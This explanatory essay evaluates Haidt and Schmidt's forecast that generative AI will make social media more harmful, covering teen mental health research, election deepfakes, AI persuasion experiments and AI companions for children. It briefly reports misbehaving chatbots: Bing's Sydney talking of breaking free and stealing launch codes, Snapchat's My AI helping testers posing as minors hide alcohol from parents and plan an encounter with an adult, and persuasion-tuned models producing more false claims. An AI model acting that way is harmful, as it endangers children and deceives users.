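# Jonathan Haidt and Eric Schmidt's argument that generative AI will worsen social media

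## The argument and the view of social media behind it

*AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic* is an essay by Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The Atlantic published it on 5 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Haidt and Schmidt argue that generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, will worsen the harms social media already causes.

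Haidt and Schmidt argue that AI can do damage without having aims of its own, because companies, advertisers, foreign agents and ordinary people already use it for their own ends, and those uses worsen problems the internet already had. They open with a conversation from February 2023, when much of the public worry was about machines with hostile aims. In it, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, code-named Sydney, produced text for a New York Times journalist about wanting to be free and stealing nuclear launch codes. The text also mentioned making people argue until they kill each other, which Haidt and Schmidt remark social media was already doing.

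In *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*, a post on his newsletter After Babel, Haidt writes that the collaboration began when Schmidt contacted him after reading an early version of his 2022 Atlantic essay on what social media had done to American institutions. They met for lunch in New York that October. Haidt brought his graphs of teenage mental illness. Schmidt, who had recently co-written a book on AI with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher, shared his worries as an engineer about where the technology was going. An MIT engineering group that Huttenlocher organised later reviewed the technical feasibility of their proposals.

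The post also includes a passage from the first draft in which Schmidt describes what he had misjudged. He had "an overly rosy view of human nature", assumed that connecting everybody was good in itself, and did not see how much damage a small number of trolls and foreign agents could do with a large audience. He also underestimated tribalism. Every platform wanted more engagement (users' time, clicks and reactions), and during the 2010s the industry discovered that partisanship and us-versus-them conflict were among the most reliable ways to get it.

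The two men settled on four threats:

1. AI will wash far more garbage into public conversation.
2. AI "super-influencers", personas possibly tailored to one person, will make it easier for companies, criminals and foreign agents to manipulate people.
3. AI will make social media more addictive for children and so worsen teenage mental illness.
4. AI will strengthen authoritarian regimes and weaken liberal democracies.

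They proposed five reforms:

1. Have platforms check who, or what, is behind every account.
2. Label pictures, video and sound made with AI.
3. Make platforms share data with users, officials and researchers.
4. Make platforms liable for some of what they choose to promote.
5. Raise the age of "internet adulthood" from 13 to 16, and enforce it.

Haidt and Schmidt predicted that social media's problems would be visibly worse by the next presidential election and would keep growing afterwards. They asked readers to think of the problems social media was causing in 2023, especially polarisation, social fragmentation, disinformation and poor mental health, and to imagine a malevolent deity turning up the dials on all of them within 18 months, in time for the election, "and then just keep cranking". Eighteen months from publication was 5 November 2024, election day. The forecast is hard to score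 because they gave no figure for how much worse the problems would get and no way to measure them. They were confident about the direction, writing that AI seemed "almost certain" to make social media far more destructive.

### How the argument fits together

Haidt and Schmidt do not set their reasoning out as a proof, but it comes apart fairly cleanly:

- Social media has already damaged democracy and the mental health of adolescents.
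- The damage comes from competition for engagement, which platforms turn into advertising revenue.
- Generative AI makes engaging and manipulative content cheaper and better.
- The companies' incentives are the same as before.
- So the damage will grow.

The claim about engagement has good documentary support. *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), a World Happiness Report chapter by Haidt and his NYU colleague Zachary Rausch, quotes internal messages that surfaced in lawsuits. One email to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave the overall goal as "total teen time spent". A senior data scientist at Meta worried that chasing more sessions gave the company a reason to make its product more addictive without making it much more valuable. Lawyers suing the companies picked most of these quotations, so the quotations are a poor sample of what staff usually thought. They do establish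 that time spent was a target, but they can't show whether hitting that target made anyone depressed.

Haidt and Schmidt use TikTok to support their claim that AI increases engagement. Its recommendation algorithm tailors each user's feed more closely than its rivals' did. By 2023, 58 percent of American teenagers said they used TikTok daily, and other platforms were copying it. Haidt and Schmidt expected the same commercial incentives to favour artificial friends that flatter children and make no demands of them.

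The threats don't all depend on the same premises. Propagandists and scammers don't sell advertising, and fakes that are cheap to make help them whatever the platform's business model, though a feed that rewards outrage will spread their work further. The threat to children depends on every step of the argument, including the premise that social media was already harming adolescents in 2023. If it wasn't, AI had no existing harm to amplify, and Haidt and Schmidt would have to show that AI hurts children in some other way.

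Haidt and Schmidt also assume, without saying so, that better content will change what people do. American teenagers already average nearly five hours a day on social media, by Haidt and Rausch's figures, which limits how much their use can grow.

On democracy, the essay relies mainly on a review of political-science research. Most of the associations the review reported between digital media use and trust looked bad for democracy, though these too are only associations. Researchers have disagreed most about social media's effects on adolescents, and there is now enough evidence on that question to test the premise properly.

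### The phone-based childhood

In his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*, Haidt argues that a play-based childhood gave way to a "phone-based childhood", in which play and social life moved onto smartphones. Adults had been allowing less unsupervised play since the 1990s. In the early 2010s, teenagers switched from flip phones to smartphones with social media. From about 2012, anxiety, depression and self-harm rose among teenagers in many countries, especially among girls, and Haidt thinks the phones were a major cause.

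He also thinks the harm is partly collective, because once everyone is on a platform, a teenager who quits alone loses her friends. Haidt and Rausch cite a 2023 experiment by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in which college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When most others on campus would be quitting too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would have paid to quit.

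In their 2026 chapter, Haidt and Rausch separate two questions that the debate had mixed up: whether social media is safe for adolescents now, and whether it caused the rise in mental illness after 2012. They call themselves the prosecution and ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, the preponderance of the evidence, because they argue that making children wait until 16 would do little harm even if it proved unnecessary. Of their seven lines of evidence, three are testimony (surveys of young people, surveys of the adults around them, and company documents) and four are kinds of academic study.

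Young people's views of social media are mixed. In a Harris poll of Americans aged 18 to 27, 47 percent wished TikTok had never existed, and 15 percent said the same of YouTube. A quarter of teenage girls told the Pew Research Center that social media harms their mental health, but 74 percent of teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives.

In a survey of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, the heaviest users of social media, at five hours a day or more, met the criteria for depression about twice as often as those who used it for less than an hour. For girls the ratio was 2.65. Natural experiments provide some evidence of causation. As broadband reached parts of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States at different times, mental health worsened where it arrived, mostly among the young and among women and girls. Haidt and Rausch admit that nearly all of these experiments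 track broadband rather than social media, and that the one good study of a platform covers the desktop version of Facebook from 2004 to 2006.

The trials ought to carry the most weight, because random assignment rules out the explanation that unhappy people scroll more. Haidt and Rausch rely on a meta-analysis by Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), *The effects of social media restriction*, which pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants. In each trial, researchers told some people to cut down or quit for a set period and compared them with others. The meta-analysis reports the difference between the groups as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations and conventionally counts as small at 0.2. With problematic studies removed, the improvement was 0.19 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. Over all measures of well-being it was 0.17, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08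 to 0.27. Burnell and colleagues saw "only weak support" for restriction in these results.

All of those samples were college students or adults, with a mean age of about 23. Haidt and Rausch acknowledge this in *The Case Against Social Media*, the shorter version of their case on After Babel, where they write of "young adult participants" and note that nobody could ethically assign ten-year-olds to years of Instagram. They think this limit strengthens their case, because a few weeks off in one's twenties, with one's friends still online, should understate what years of heavy use do during puberty. They may be right, but the trials can't show it, and they still conclude in the chapter that cutting back improves "adolescent mental health".

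The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and Rausch answer that he included trials of only a day or two, when people feel something like withdrawal. A reanalysis of his data found an effect of −0.175 for trials under a week and +0.156 for longer ones. Their explanation is plausible, but Burnell and colleagues found no consistent effect of length in their own set of trials.

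Haidt and Rausch calculate from effects of this size that clinical depression would fall by about one-third among young adults who cut back on social media for two weeks. On a common well-being scale, the mean is 51, the standard deviation is 7, and a score below 41 indicates probable depression. If scores follow a normal curve, about 7.7 percent of people fall below that line. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the pooled gain on well-being outcomes, about 5 percent would. A small average change can therefore matter a good deal at the low end of the scale. But the calculation assumes that people near the line gain as much as everyone else, and that the gains volunteers made in a short trial would hold for a population.

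### Odgers's objection, and an independent check

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed *The Anxious Generation* for Nature in March 2024 and accused Haidt of mistaking correlation for cause (Odgers, 2024, *The Great Rewiring*). Platformer's *Inside the debate over The Anxious Generation* quotes her as saying that the book's central claim "is not supported by science" and reports that a growing number of researchers were making similar criticisms. Odgers argued that studies following young people over time suggest that those who already have problems use the platforms more, or differently. She pointed instead to discrimination, economic hardship, the opioid epidemic and the lasting effects of the 2008 financial crisis on poor families, and warned that blaming social media might distract from them.

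Haidt replied within weeks, in After Babel's *Yes, Social Media Really Is a Cause of the Epidemic*. He wrote that 16 of the 22 experiments he had listed found significant evidence of harm, or of benefit from getting off social media. He granted that counting studies doesn't settle the question, but argued that if social media had no effect, the results should scatter in both directions, and hardly any experiments show it doing people good. He also disputed Odgers's alternative explanation. Teenage depression was flat through the 2000s and rose about four years after the crash, as the economy recovered. It rose in Australia and the Nordic countries too. Odgers's account implies that poorer teenagers should have fared worse, but when the psychologist Jean Twenge split American teenagers by family income, she found that richer ones fared worse after 2012.

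This seriously weakens the 2008 explanation. It does less to establish Haidt's own, since other rival explanations remain. By 2026 he was wording the historical claim more carefully. He and Rausch concede that their evidence doesn't prove the rise was largely due to social media, and claim only that it makes this much more plausible. They still dispute Odgers's reading of the studies that follow people over time, and say that none of the three she cited shows causation running only from symptoms to social media use. They also acknowledge a 2025 study in which social media use did not predict later symptoms in either sex.

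The strongest independent check is *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis in JAMA Pediatrics of 153 studies that followed children over time. The correlation between social media use and depression was 0.09 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.12), which means social media use accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in depression. The link was stronger at ages 12 to 15 than at 6 to 11, much as Haidt would expect. It was weaker over longer follow-ups, with a coefficient of 0.12 up to one year and 0.03 beyond three. Only about a fifth of the effect sizes adjusted for how the children were doing at the start, and Teague and colleagues state that causality cannot be inferred.

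Specialists disagreed about what the result means. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*, Amy Orben of Cambridge said it strengthened the case that there might be harm. She called for action to protect children but stressed that struggling children may simply spend more time online. Ferguson thought effects this small could be noise. The World Happiness Report (2026), which includes Haidt's chapter, reports that among girls in the UK and Ireland, going from a low to a high sense of belonging at school was associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as that associated with going from heavy to light social media use.

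Heavy social media use probably harms some adolescents, but the average effect looks small, and nobody has shown that it explains most of the rise since 2012.

### What a partly true premise does to the AI argument

Mattingly reports in *Expert Warns of Next Online Danger Coming for Kids* that Haidt told USA Today AI will "take all the pathways of harm from social media and multiply them". How much harm this would add depends largely on how much social media already causes. A small average effect is still fairly small when doubled, so the prediction that AI will accelerate an epidemic is much weaker if social media was only a minor contributor to that epidemic.

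The multiplier is also uncertain. If better algorithms had been making platforms steadily worse for mental health, later cohorts should show a stronger link between social media use and depression. Teague and colleagues compared exposure before and after 2012 and reported a stronger link with substance use after 2012, but no such change for depression. This is a weak test because there were so few studies to compare, but it bears on the trend Haidt and Schmidt extrapolate. Haidt's usual answer is that platforms can change dramatically in a few years, while reviews take five or more to appear. He is right about the lag. Teague's team searched up to August 2024 and found too few studies of generative AI chatbots to analyse them across outcomes. But the lack of research doesn't show that Haidt and Schmidt's alarm is justified.

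The argument is stronger for what Haidt and Rausch call direct harms, such as bullying, sexual advances from strangers and sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate images. They know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents experience these every year. In an internal Instagram survey, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week, and in 2022 Snap was receiving about 10,000 reports of sextortion a month. Each of these harms has a perpetrator and a victim, so researchers can find them without relying on correlations. Perpetrators are limited partly by the work of making a convincing picture or keeping up a false friendship, and generative AI reduces that work whether or not Odgers is right about depression.

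AI could still be harmful if her account of the causation is right. If unhappy teenagers turn to the platforms most, a more absorbing feed or a more attentive chatbot will presumably draw them in first, and how it would then affect them is an open question.

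## Fakes, persuasive bots and authoritarian states

The three predicted threats to public debate mostly involve adults, and the United States has held two national elections since May 2023 in which the predictions could have come true.

### Flooding the zone

In 2018 Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, told the journalist Michael Lewis that the way to deal with the media was "to flood the zone with shit". Haidt and Schmidt take this to mean that propagandists don't need anyone to believe any particular item. They only want to leave people disoriented, distrustful and angry, and enough eye-catching material will do that. In 2020 Renée DiResta, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, predicted that AI would soon make Bannon's strategy available to anyone. Haidt and Schmidt thought this had happened by the spring of 2023, when fake photographs of police arresting Trump and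 of the pope in a puffer jacket were circulating.

People quickly recognized the Trump pictures as fakes, which reassured some observers. Haidt and Schmidt replied that this missed Bannon's point. They argued that every fake, even a harmless one of the pope, makes people slower to trust anything, and that people who trust nothing are free to believe whatever they like. They expected fake video with a matching voice to be worse because it would work like an optical illusion, in which one line still looks longer to someone who knows that both are the same length. In his newsletter, Haidt added that AI would worsen conflict between groups by flooding everyone with "high-quality video evidence that the other side is worse than Hitler".

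Evidence from the 2024 elections counts against the simplest version of this forecast. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they report that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to read out remarks he had typed, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, in each of the 39 deceptive cases, a similar fake made without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

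Older methods were also more common. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the American election, found seven times as many "cheap fakes" as AI-made ones, including a clip of Kamala Harris slowed down to make her seem to slur. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's main elections. In the best-known AI case, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received a call that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary, but a human impersonator could have recorded the same message. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* cites the Alan Turing Institute, which found no significant evidence that AI altered election results.

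Kapoor and Narayanan think demand explains this. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, and a crude fake serves them about as well as a polished one. AI makes misinformation easier to produce but not to distribute, so extra fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans.

This is a good argument against the idea that deepfakes swing elections, but it only partly answers Haidt and Schmidt, who had said that fakes needn't persuade anyone. They were worried about flooding, which depends on the number of fakes. At a few hundred dollars each, ten thousand fakes would cost millions, even though one costs little. A list of 78 known cases is also a poor guide to how many fakes there are. Kapoor and Narayanan also set aside the "liar's dividend", the advantage politicians gain when they can dismiss real but embarrassing footage as AI-made. They call it a real danger,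 and it is close to the loss of trust that Haidt and Schmidt predicted.

The German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung ran a more direct test, which the economist Filipe Campante and colleagues analysed in 2025. The newspaper showed a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell AI images from photographs. Those readers then rated news, including the Süddeutsche's own, as slightly less trustworthy, as Haidt and Schmidt would expect. But they also visited its site more often and were less likely to cancel their subscriptions. Readers of a serious newspaper are perhaps the people least likely to give up on news altogether, but for them at least, distrust increased the value of a source they thought reliable.

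### The 2026 midterms

AI fakes did reach American politics in large numbers, two years later than forecast, and many came from the campaigns and their allies. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put spending on AI-made political ads at $137 million by mid-October. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) quotes the project as calling that count "almost certainly" too low, and gives the figure for the whole 2024 cycle as $50,000. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total after the vote at $187 million and reported that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

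Some of these ads were the kind Haidt had in mind. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". According to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had helped make them. AI ads were still a small part of what voters saw. Total political ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI ads accounted for under 3 percent of it.

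AI-generated political ads don't seem to have worked very well either. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republicans suffered heavy losses up and down the ballot. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas. Election results are weak evidence about whether ads work, since a party that loses badly might have lost by more without them, but these results do rule out a large, general advantage for the side with more deepfakes.

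The evidence about trust consists mostly of people's worries. Before the vote, experts told Axios that voters might start to doubt what was real as well as believe what was fake (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*). *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes survey data in which election officials named damage to public trust as one of their main concerns about AI. The officials are well placed to notice such damage, but a survey of their concerns doesn't measure it.

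### AI super-influencers

Haidt and Schmidt explain the second threat, manipulation by AI personas, by analogy with a casino. A slot machine already uses dozens of psychological tricks to keep people playing. The casino would earn far more if it could build a new machine for each player, matching the visuals, sounds and payouts to that player's weaknesses. Haidt and Schmidt think personalised feeds already do roughly this. With generative AI, the casino could also create charming greeters and croupiers for each customer. It would base them on a profile of the customer's tastes and on the photographs, messages and voices of the customer's friends, to win the customer's trust and money.

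Haidt and Schmidt cited Replika, which let people customise an AI companion for $300, as evidence that this was already beginning. Hundreds of thousands of customers had apparently found their companions better company than the people they might meet on a dating app. Haidt and Schmidt also imagined a betting site with a flirtatious AI that watches the game with the customer and subtly encourages more bets.

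The comparison depends on AI being persuasive, and much more so when it knows who it is talking to. Researchers have found strong evidence that AI can persuade people, but surprisingly little that this knowledge makes it much more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A model instructed to persuade moved people 9.4 points on average, relative to a control group who had no such conversation.

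The models persuaded people mainly with facts, or what looked like facts. Telling a model to argue from information and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. Techniques that psychologists recommend, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. With the information instruction, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making more claims, because a model told to fabricate was no more persuasive.

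Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates, rather than policies, during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people spent about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, put this at about four times the average effect of the political ads that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. The effect was still much smaller than on policy questions, presumably because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before.

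Newer models beat skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the topics, and paid them to prepare. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. It later persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than canvassers did, though the canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years.

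The researchers then slowed the AI to human typing speed and cut its replies from nearly 300 words to about 50. The debaters had by then practised against it, and its lead over them disappeared. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. So AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume, like Bannon's flood but directed at one person.

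Most of the effect wears off. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. In Lin and colleagues' study, about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. One conversation in the spring will therefore do little to change a vote in November. Daily conversations with an AI could renew the effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

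### Does tailoring matter?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried personalising the conversations in three ways. They gave the model the participant's opinion and the reasons for it. They trained models on conversations labelled with personal details such as age, ideology and party. They also gave a second model the same details and had it pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point, whereas the instruction to use facts added 2.29.

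Argyle, Busby and colleagues similarly report in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that AI messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Lin and colleagues found that removing personalisation did not make messages significantly less persuasive.

Some evidence does suggest that tailoring AI messages to people's politics makes them more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), participants rated AI messages that matched their politics as more persuasive, and said they would donate more to politicians who used them. The difference in donations was about $2 in $100 for a one-standard-deviation change in how liberal the participant was. But people who call a message persuasive haven't necessarily changed their minds, and they may simply like messages they already agree with.

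This evidence counts heavily against the fear of political arguments engineered for each voter, but it is less relevant to the casino. The casino's staff have an exhaustive profile, plenty of time and the customer's affection, whereas the models in these experiments had a few facts about a stranger and perhaps ten minutes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. A casino also makes its money by keeping people at the table, and a machine can be good at that without changing anyone's opinion. TikTok's success suggests that tailoring what people see holds their attention, even if tailoring an argument makes it little more persuasive.

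These experiments also differ greatly from an ordinary feed. The participants were paid volunteers, and those in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, whereas someone scrolling through videos can leave after two seconds. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word AI message on the same question, so a post in a feed loses much of that advantage. Few people sought out such conversations, either. Bode and Groome cite Pew figures showing that 8 percent of American adults used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. People who ask chatbots about politics mostly want facts, such as the date of the vote, rather than advice on whom to support.

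Haidt and Schmidt expected bots to approach voters. Campaigns and covert influence operations have reportedly begun using AI to hold text conversations with the public. How well this works on people who never agreed to take part is still unknown.

### The advantage to authoritarian states

The fourth threat Haidt and Schmidt describe is that AI, which already helps authoritarian rulers track their citizens' movements, will help them use social media to manipulate people at home and abroad. As examples, they say that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, promotes patriotism and national unity, and that the TikTok Russians saw shifted almost at once towards pro-Russian content when Russia invaded Ukraine. They ask what would happen to American TikTok if China invaded Taiwan.

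These examples are about control of a feed, which a government can use without generative AI. China's government also probably has less leverage than it had in 2023 over what Americans would see on TikTok during a Taiwan crisis, because a new joint venture took over the app's US business in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 percent of the venture, and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, still holds just under 20 percent.

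The review of digital media and democracy that Haidt and Schmidt cite supports them less than they suggest. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues gathered 496 studies for it and found that digital media use was linked to distrust, populism and polarisation, especially in established democracies. But they also found that people who used digital media took part in politics more and were better informed, and many of those results came from autocracies and emerging democracies. If AI amplifies the effects of social media, it could amplify some of these benefits too.

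The better evidence for the fourth threat comes from covert operations. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) reports that American intelligence officials declassified reports before the 2024 election showing that foreign influence operations were experimenting with AI. By October 2026, at least one operation had moved beyond experimenting. According to Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026), OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write stories under their names. They were trying to place almost 100 of these stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the stories read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

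This avoids the obstacle that Kapoor and Narayanan identified, because a real newspaper already has readers and some credibility. But the figure is only a count of stories and doesn't show how many people read or believed them.

Governments also aren't the only ones who can afford persuasive AI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues paired a small open model, which anyone can download, with a second model that chose its most persuasive replies. The small model then persuaded people as well as a much larger commercial one. A propaganda office with a modest budget could use this method, and so could the dissidents it targets, though the dissidents don't control what social media feeds show.

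An authoritarian state can benefit from the first threat without making any fakes. The day before the midterms, China's state news agency, Xinhua, told its readers that AI-driven disinformation was flooding American voters' feeds, and it could take most of the details from American researchers.

### How the forecast did

By election day in November 2024, at the end of the 18 months, realistic fakes were cheap and common, as Haidt and Schmidt had predicted. But they made up a small share of political misinformation, and there was no good evidence that they had changed an election result. The forecast of harm was at best premature.

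Several parts of Haidt and Schmidt's argument later came true. Spending on AI advertising rose from almost nothing to $187 million in one election cycle, and Iranian operatives ran a newsroom with made-up staff. Chatbots became more persuasive in text than expert human persuaders, which was only a guess in 2023. The prediction about personalised persuasion has held up worst so far, at least in politics.

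Nobody can yet say whether AI has made Americans more polarised or less trusting. Trust was already falling and polarisation rising before ChatGPT existed, and everyone has since been exposed to AI-generated content, so there is no unexposed group to compare them with.

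## AI companions and children

The third threat, that AI will make social media more addictive for children, was at first a prediction about feeds. Haidt and Schmidt expected platforms to keep copying TikTok's algorithm and to serve children AI-made content more engaging than anything humans could create. One in six teenagers on TikTok already said they used it "almost constantly". Haidt and Schmidt argued that children would be easier to hook than adults because they spend so much time on social media and because their prefrontal cortex, which restrains impulses, is still immature.

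Haidt and Schmidt also worried about chatbots. Snapchat had just introduced My AI, which it designed to behave like a friend. A journalist and a researcher posed as underage teenagers and asked it for help. They got advice on masking the smell of cannabis and alcohol, moving Snapchat to a device their parents wouldn't know about, and planning a "romantic" first sexual encounter with a 31-year-old man. The replies contained brief cautions followed by cheerful support. Snapchat then announced new safeguards.

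Two adults trying to get bad answers can show that safeguards are weak, but not how often real teenagers get such answers. Haidt and Schmidt thought companies might well fix the worst of this behaviour, but they expected a subtler problem to remain. They argued that an indulgent artificial friend never holds a child accountable, and that adolescents need to learn to handle relationships with people who do.

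### From feeds to friends

Haidt has since made this worry central to his case. In April 2025 he told the podcast host Ezra Klein that better content moderation would not address the main problem. He said children need to grow up among other children, where their actions have consequences and they have to deal with frustrating people. Fortune quotes him as saying that companions which obey and flatter children will produce people "no one will want to employ or marry".

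That November, in the After Babel essay *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, he told parents not to buy their children AI companions or AI toys. He wrote that "we can be confident" chatbots will replace children's human relationships rather than add to them. A footnote calls the research literature "still very sparse".

In his TED talk of April 2026, published as *Why You Should Be a Techno-Skeptic*, Haidt argued that social media companies took over children's social lives, educational technology took over their schools, and now AI companies "are coming for their relationships". He offered three principles: protect brain development through puberty, put people and books before screens in education, and beware of artificial relationships for minors. By October 2026, according to the summary of his interview in Brookings' *Parenting in an AI revolution* (2026), he saw AI as the largest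 disrupter of childhood yet.

On Scott Galloway's podcast in November 2024, Schmidt warned that a seemingly perfect AI girlfriend or boyfriend could become an obsession. He was especially worried about young men.

The argument about AI companions differs from the one in the 2023 essay. A companion app doesn't need a feed, advertisers or other users, so the small average effect of social media on depression doesn't limit how much harm it might do. For the same reason, Haidt can't use his evidence about social media to show that companion apps are harmful. His argument that the harm is partly collective doesn't apply either, because a teenager who quits a companion app on her own still has whatever friends she had before.

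### How many children use chatbots

Haidt's November essay cites a survey in which 72 percent of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. The figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). Common Sense is an advocacy group that was backing a legal ban on companions for minors, but its sample of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 was nationally representative. More than half said they used companions at least a few times a month. About a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, though 80 percent put their real friendships first.

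The survey defined companions broadly, as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), that could include ChatGPT when a teenager used it as a friend. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the report, told Education Week (2025) that the figure was so high he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he still thought a lot of children were using companions.

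A survey by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, produced a much lower figure by asking what students used AI for. It covered more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. Only 12 percent used AI for friendship or companionship, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026) reports, but 57 percent used it when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. The Jed Foundation (2026) recruited the students through 21 schools and districts enrolled in its own programmes, so they may not be typical of students across the country.

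Using a chatbot while sad also differs from using it for help with sadness. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) describes a nationally representative study in which 12 percent of young people with mental health struggles said they used generative AI for mental health support.

That kind of use seems to be growing. A RAND survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, conducted in November 2025 and published in JAMA Pediatrics, found that 19.2 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1 percent in an earlier survey. *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026) adds that 63.3 percent of the users had not discussed it with anyone. The Washington Times (2026) notes that use was more common at 18 to 21 than at 12 to 17, so the figure for children alone is below 19.2 percent.

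The best source on younger children is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of the 9- to 12-year-olds, 58 percent had used a chatbot, although most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13. Among all the children who used AI, 37 percent had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group, or about 8 percent of all the children surveyed, sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

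### How a companion could do harm

Haidt's objections to companions involve several mechanisms, and they need different kinds of evidence.

He argues first that companions displace practice with real people. Children become socially competent by spending a great deal of time with other children, and hours with a chatbot reduce that time. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one state. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with a human peer.

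But a preference doesn't show how children actually spend their time. An hour with a chatbot could replace an hour of TikTok and leave friendships unchanged. In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 40 percent of children who used AI had practised conversations or social skills with it. The share was 47 percent among those who found it hard to make friends and 37 percent among those who didn't. Researchers would still need to find out whether this practice helps children with people, which a survey at one point in time can't show.

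Flattery is a separate problem. A child who is rude or selfish with a friend may lose the friend, and that teaches her not to be, but she can't learn this from a companion that stays pleasant whatever she does. Companies could partly fix the problem by building chatbots that disagree more, though they would lose some engagement. In his TED talk, Haidt makes a version of the objection that no redesign would answer. If machines could be excellent friends and partners, he says, we would no longer need to depend on other people, and nobody would depend on us. He thinks people can't be happy without mattering to someone. This is a claim about what makes a good life, so readers may accept it without data on chatbots.

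The third mechanism Haidt describes involves companies putting chatbots into dolls and teddy bears. These toys respond instantly, while parents are often busy. Haidt suggests that a small child's attachment system, which directs the child toward whoever responds, "may well imprint or focus on the chatbot", and that this could weaken the bond with the parents. He cites no study of this in the talk.

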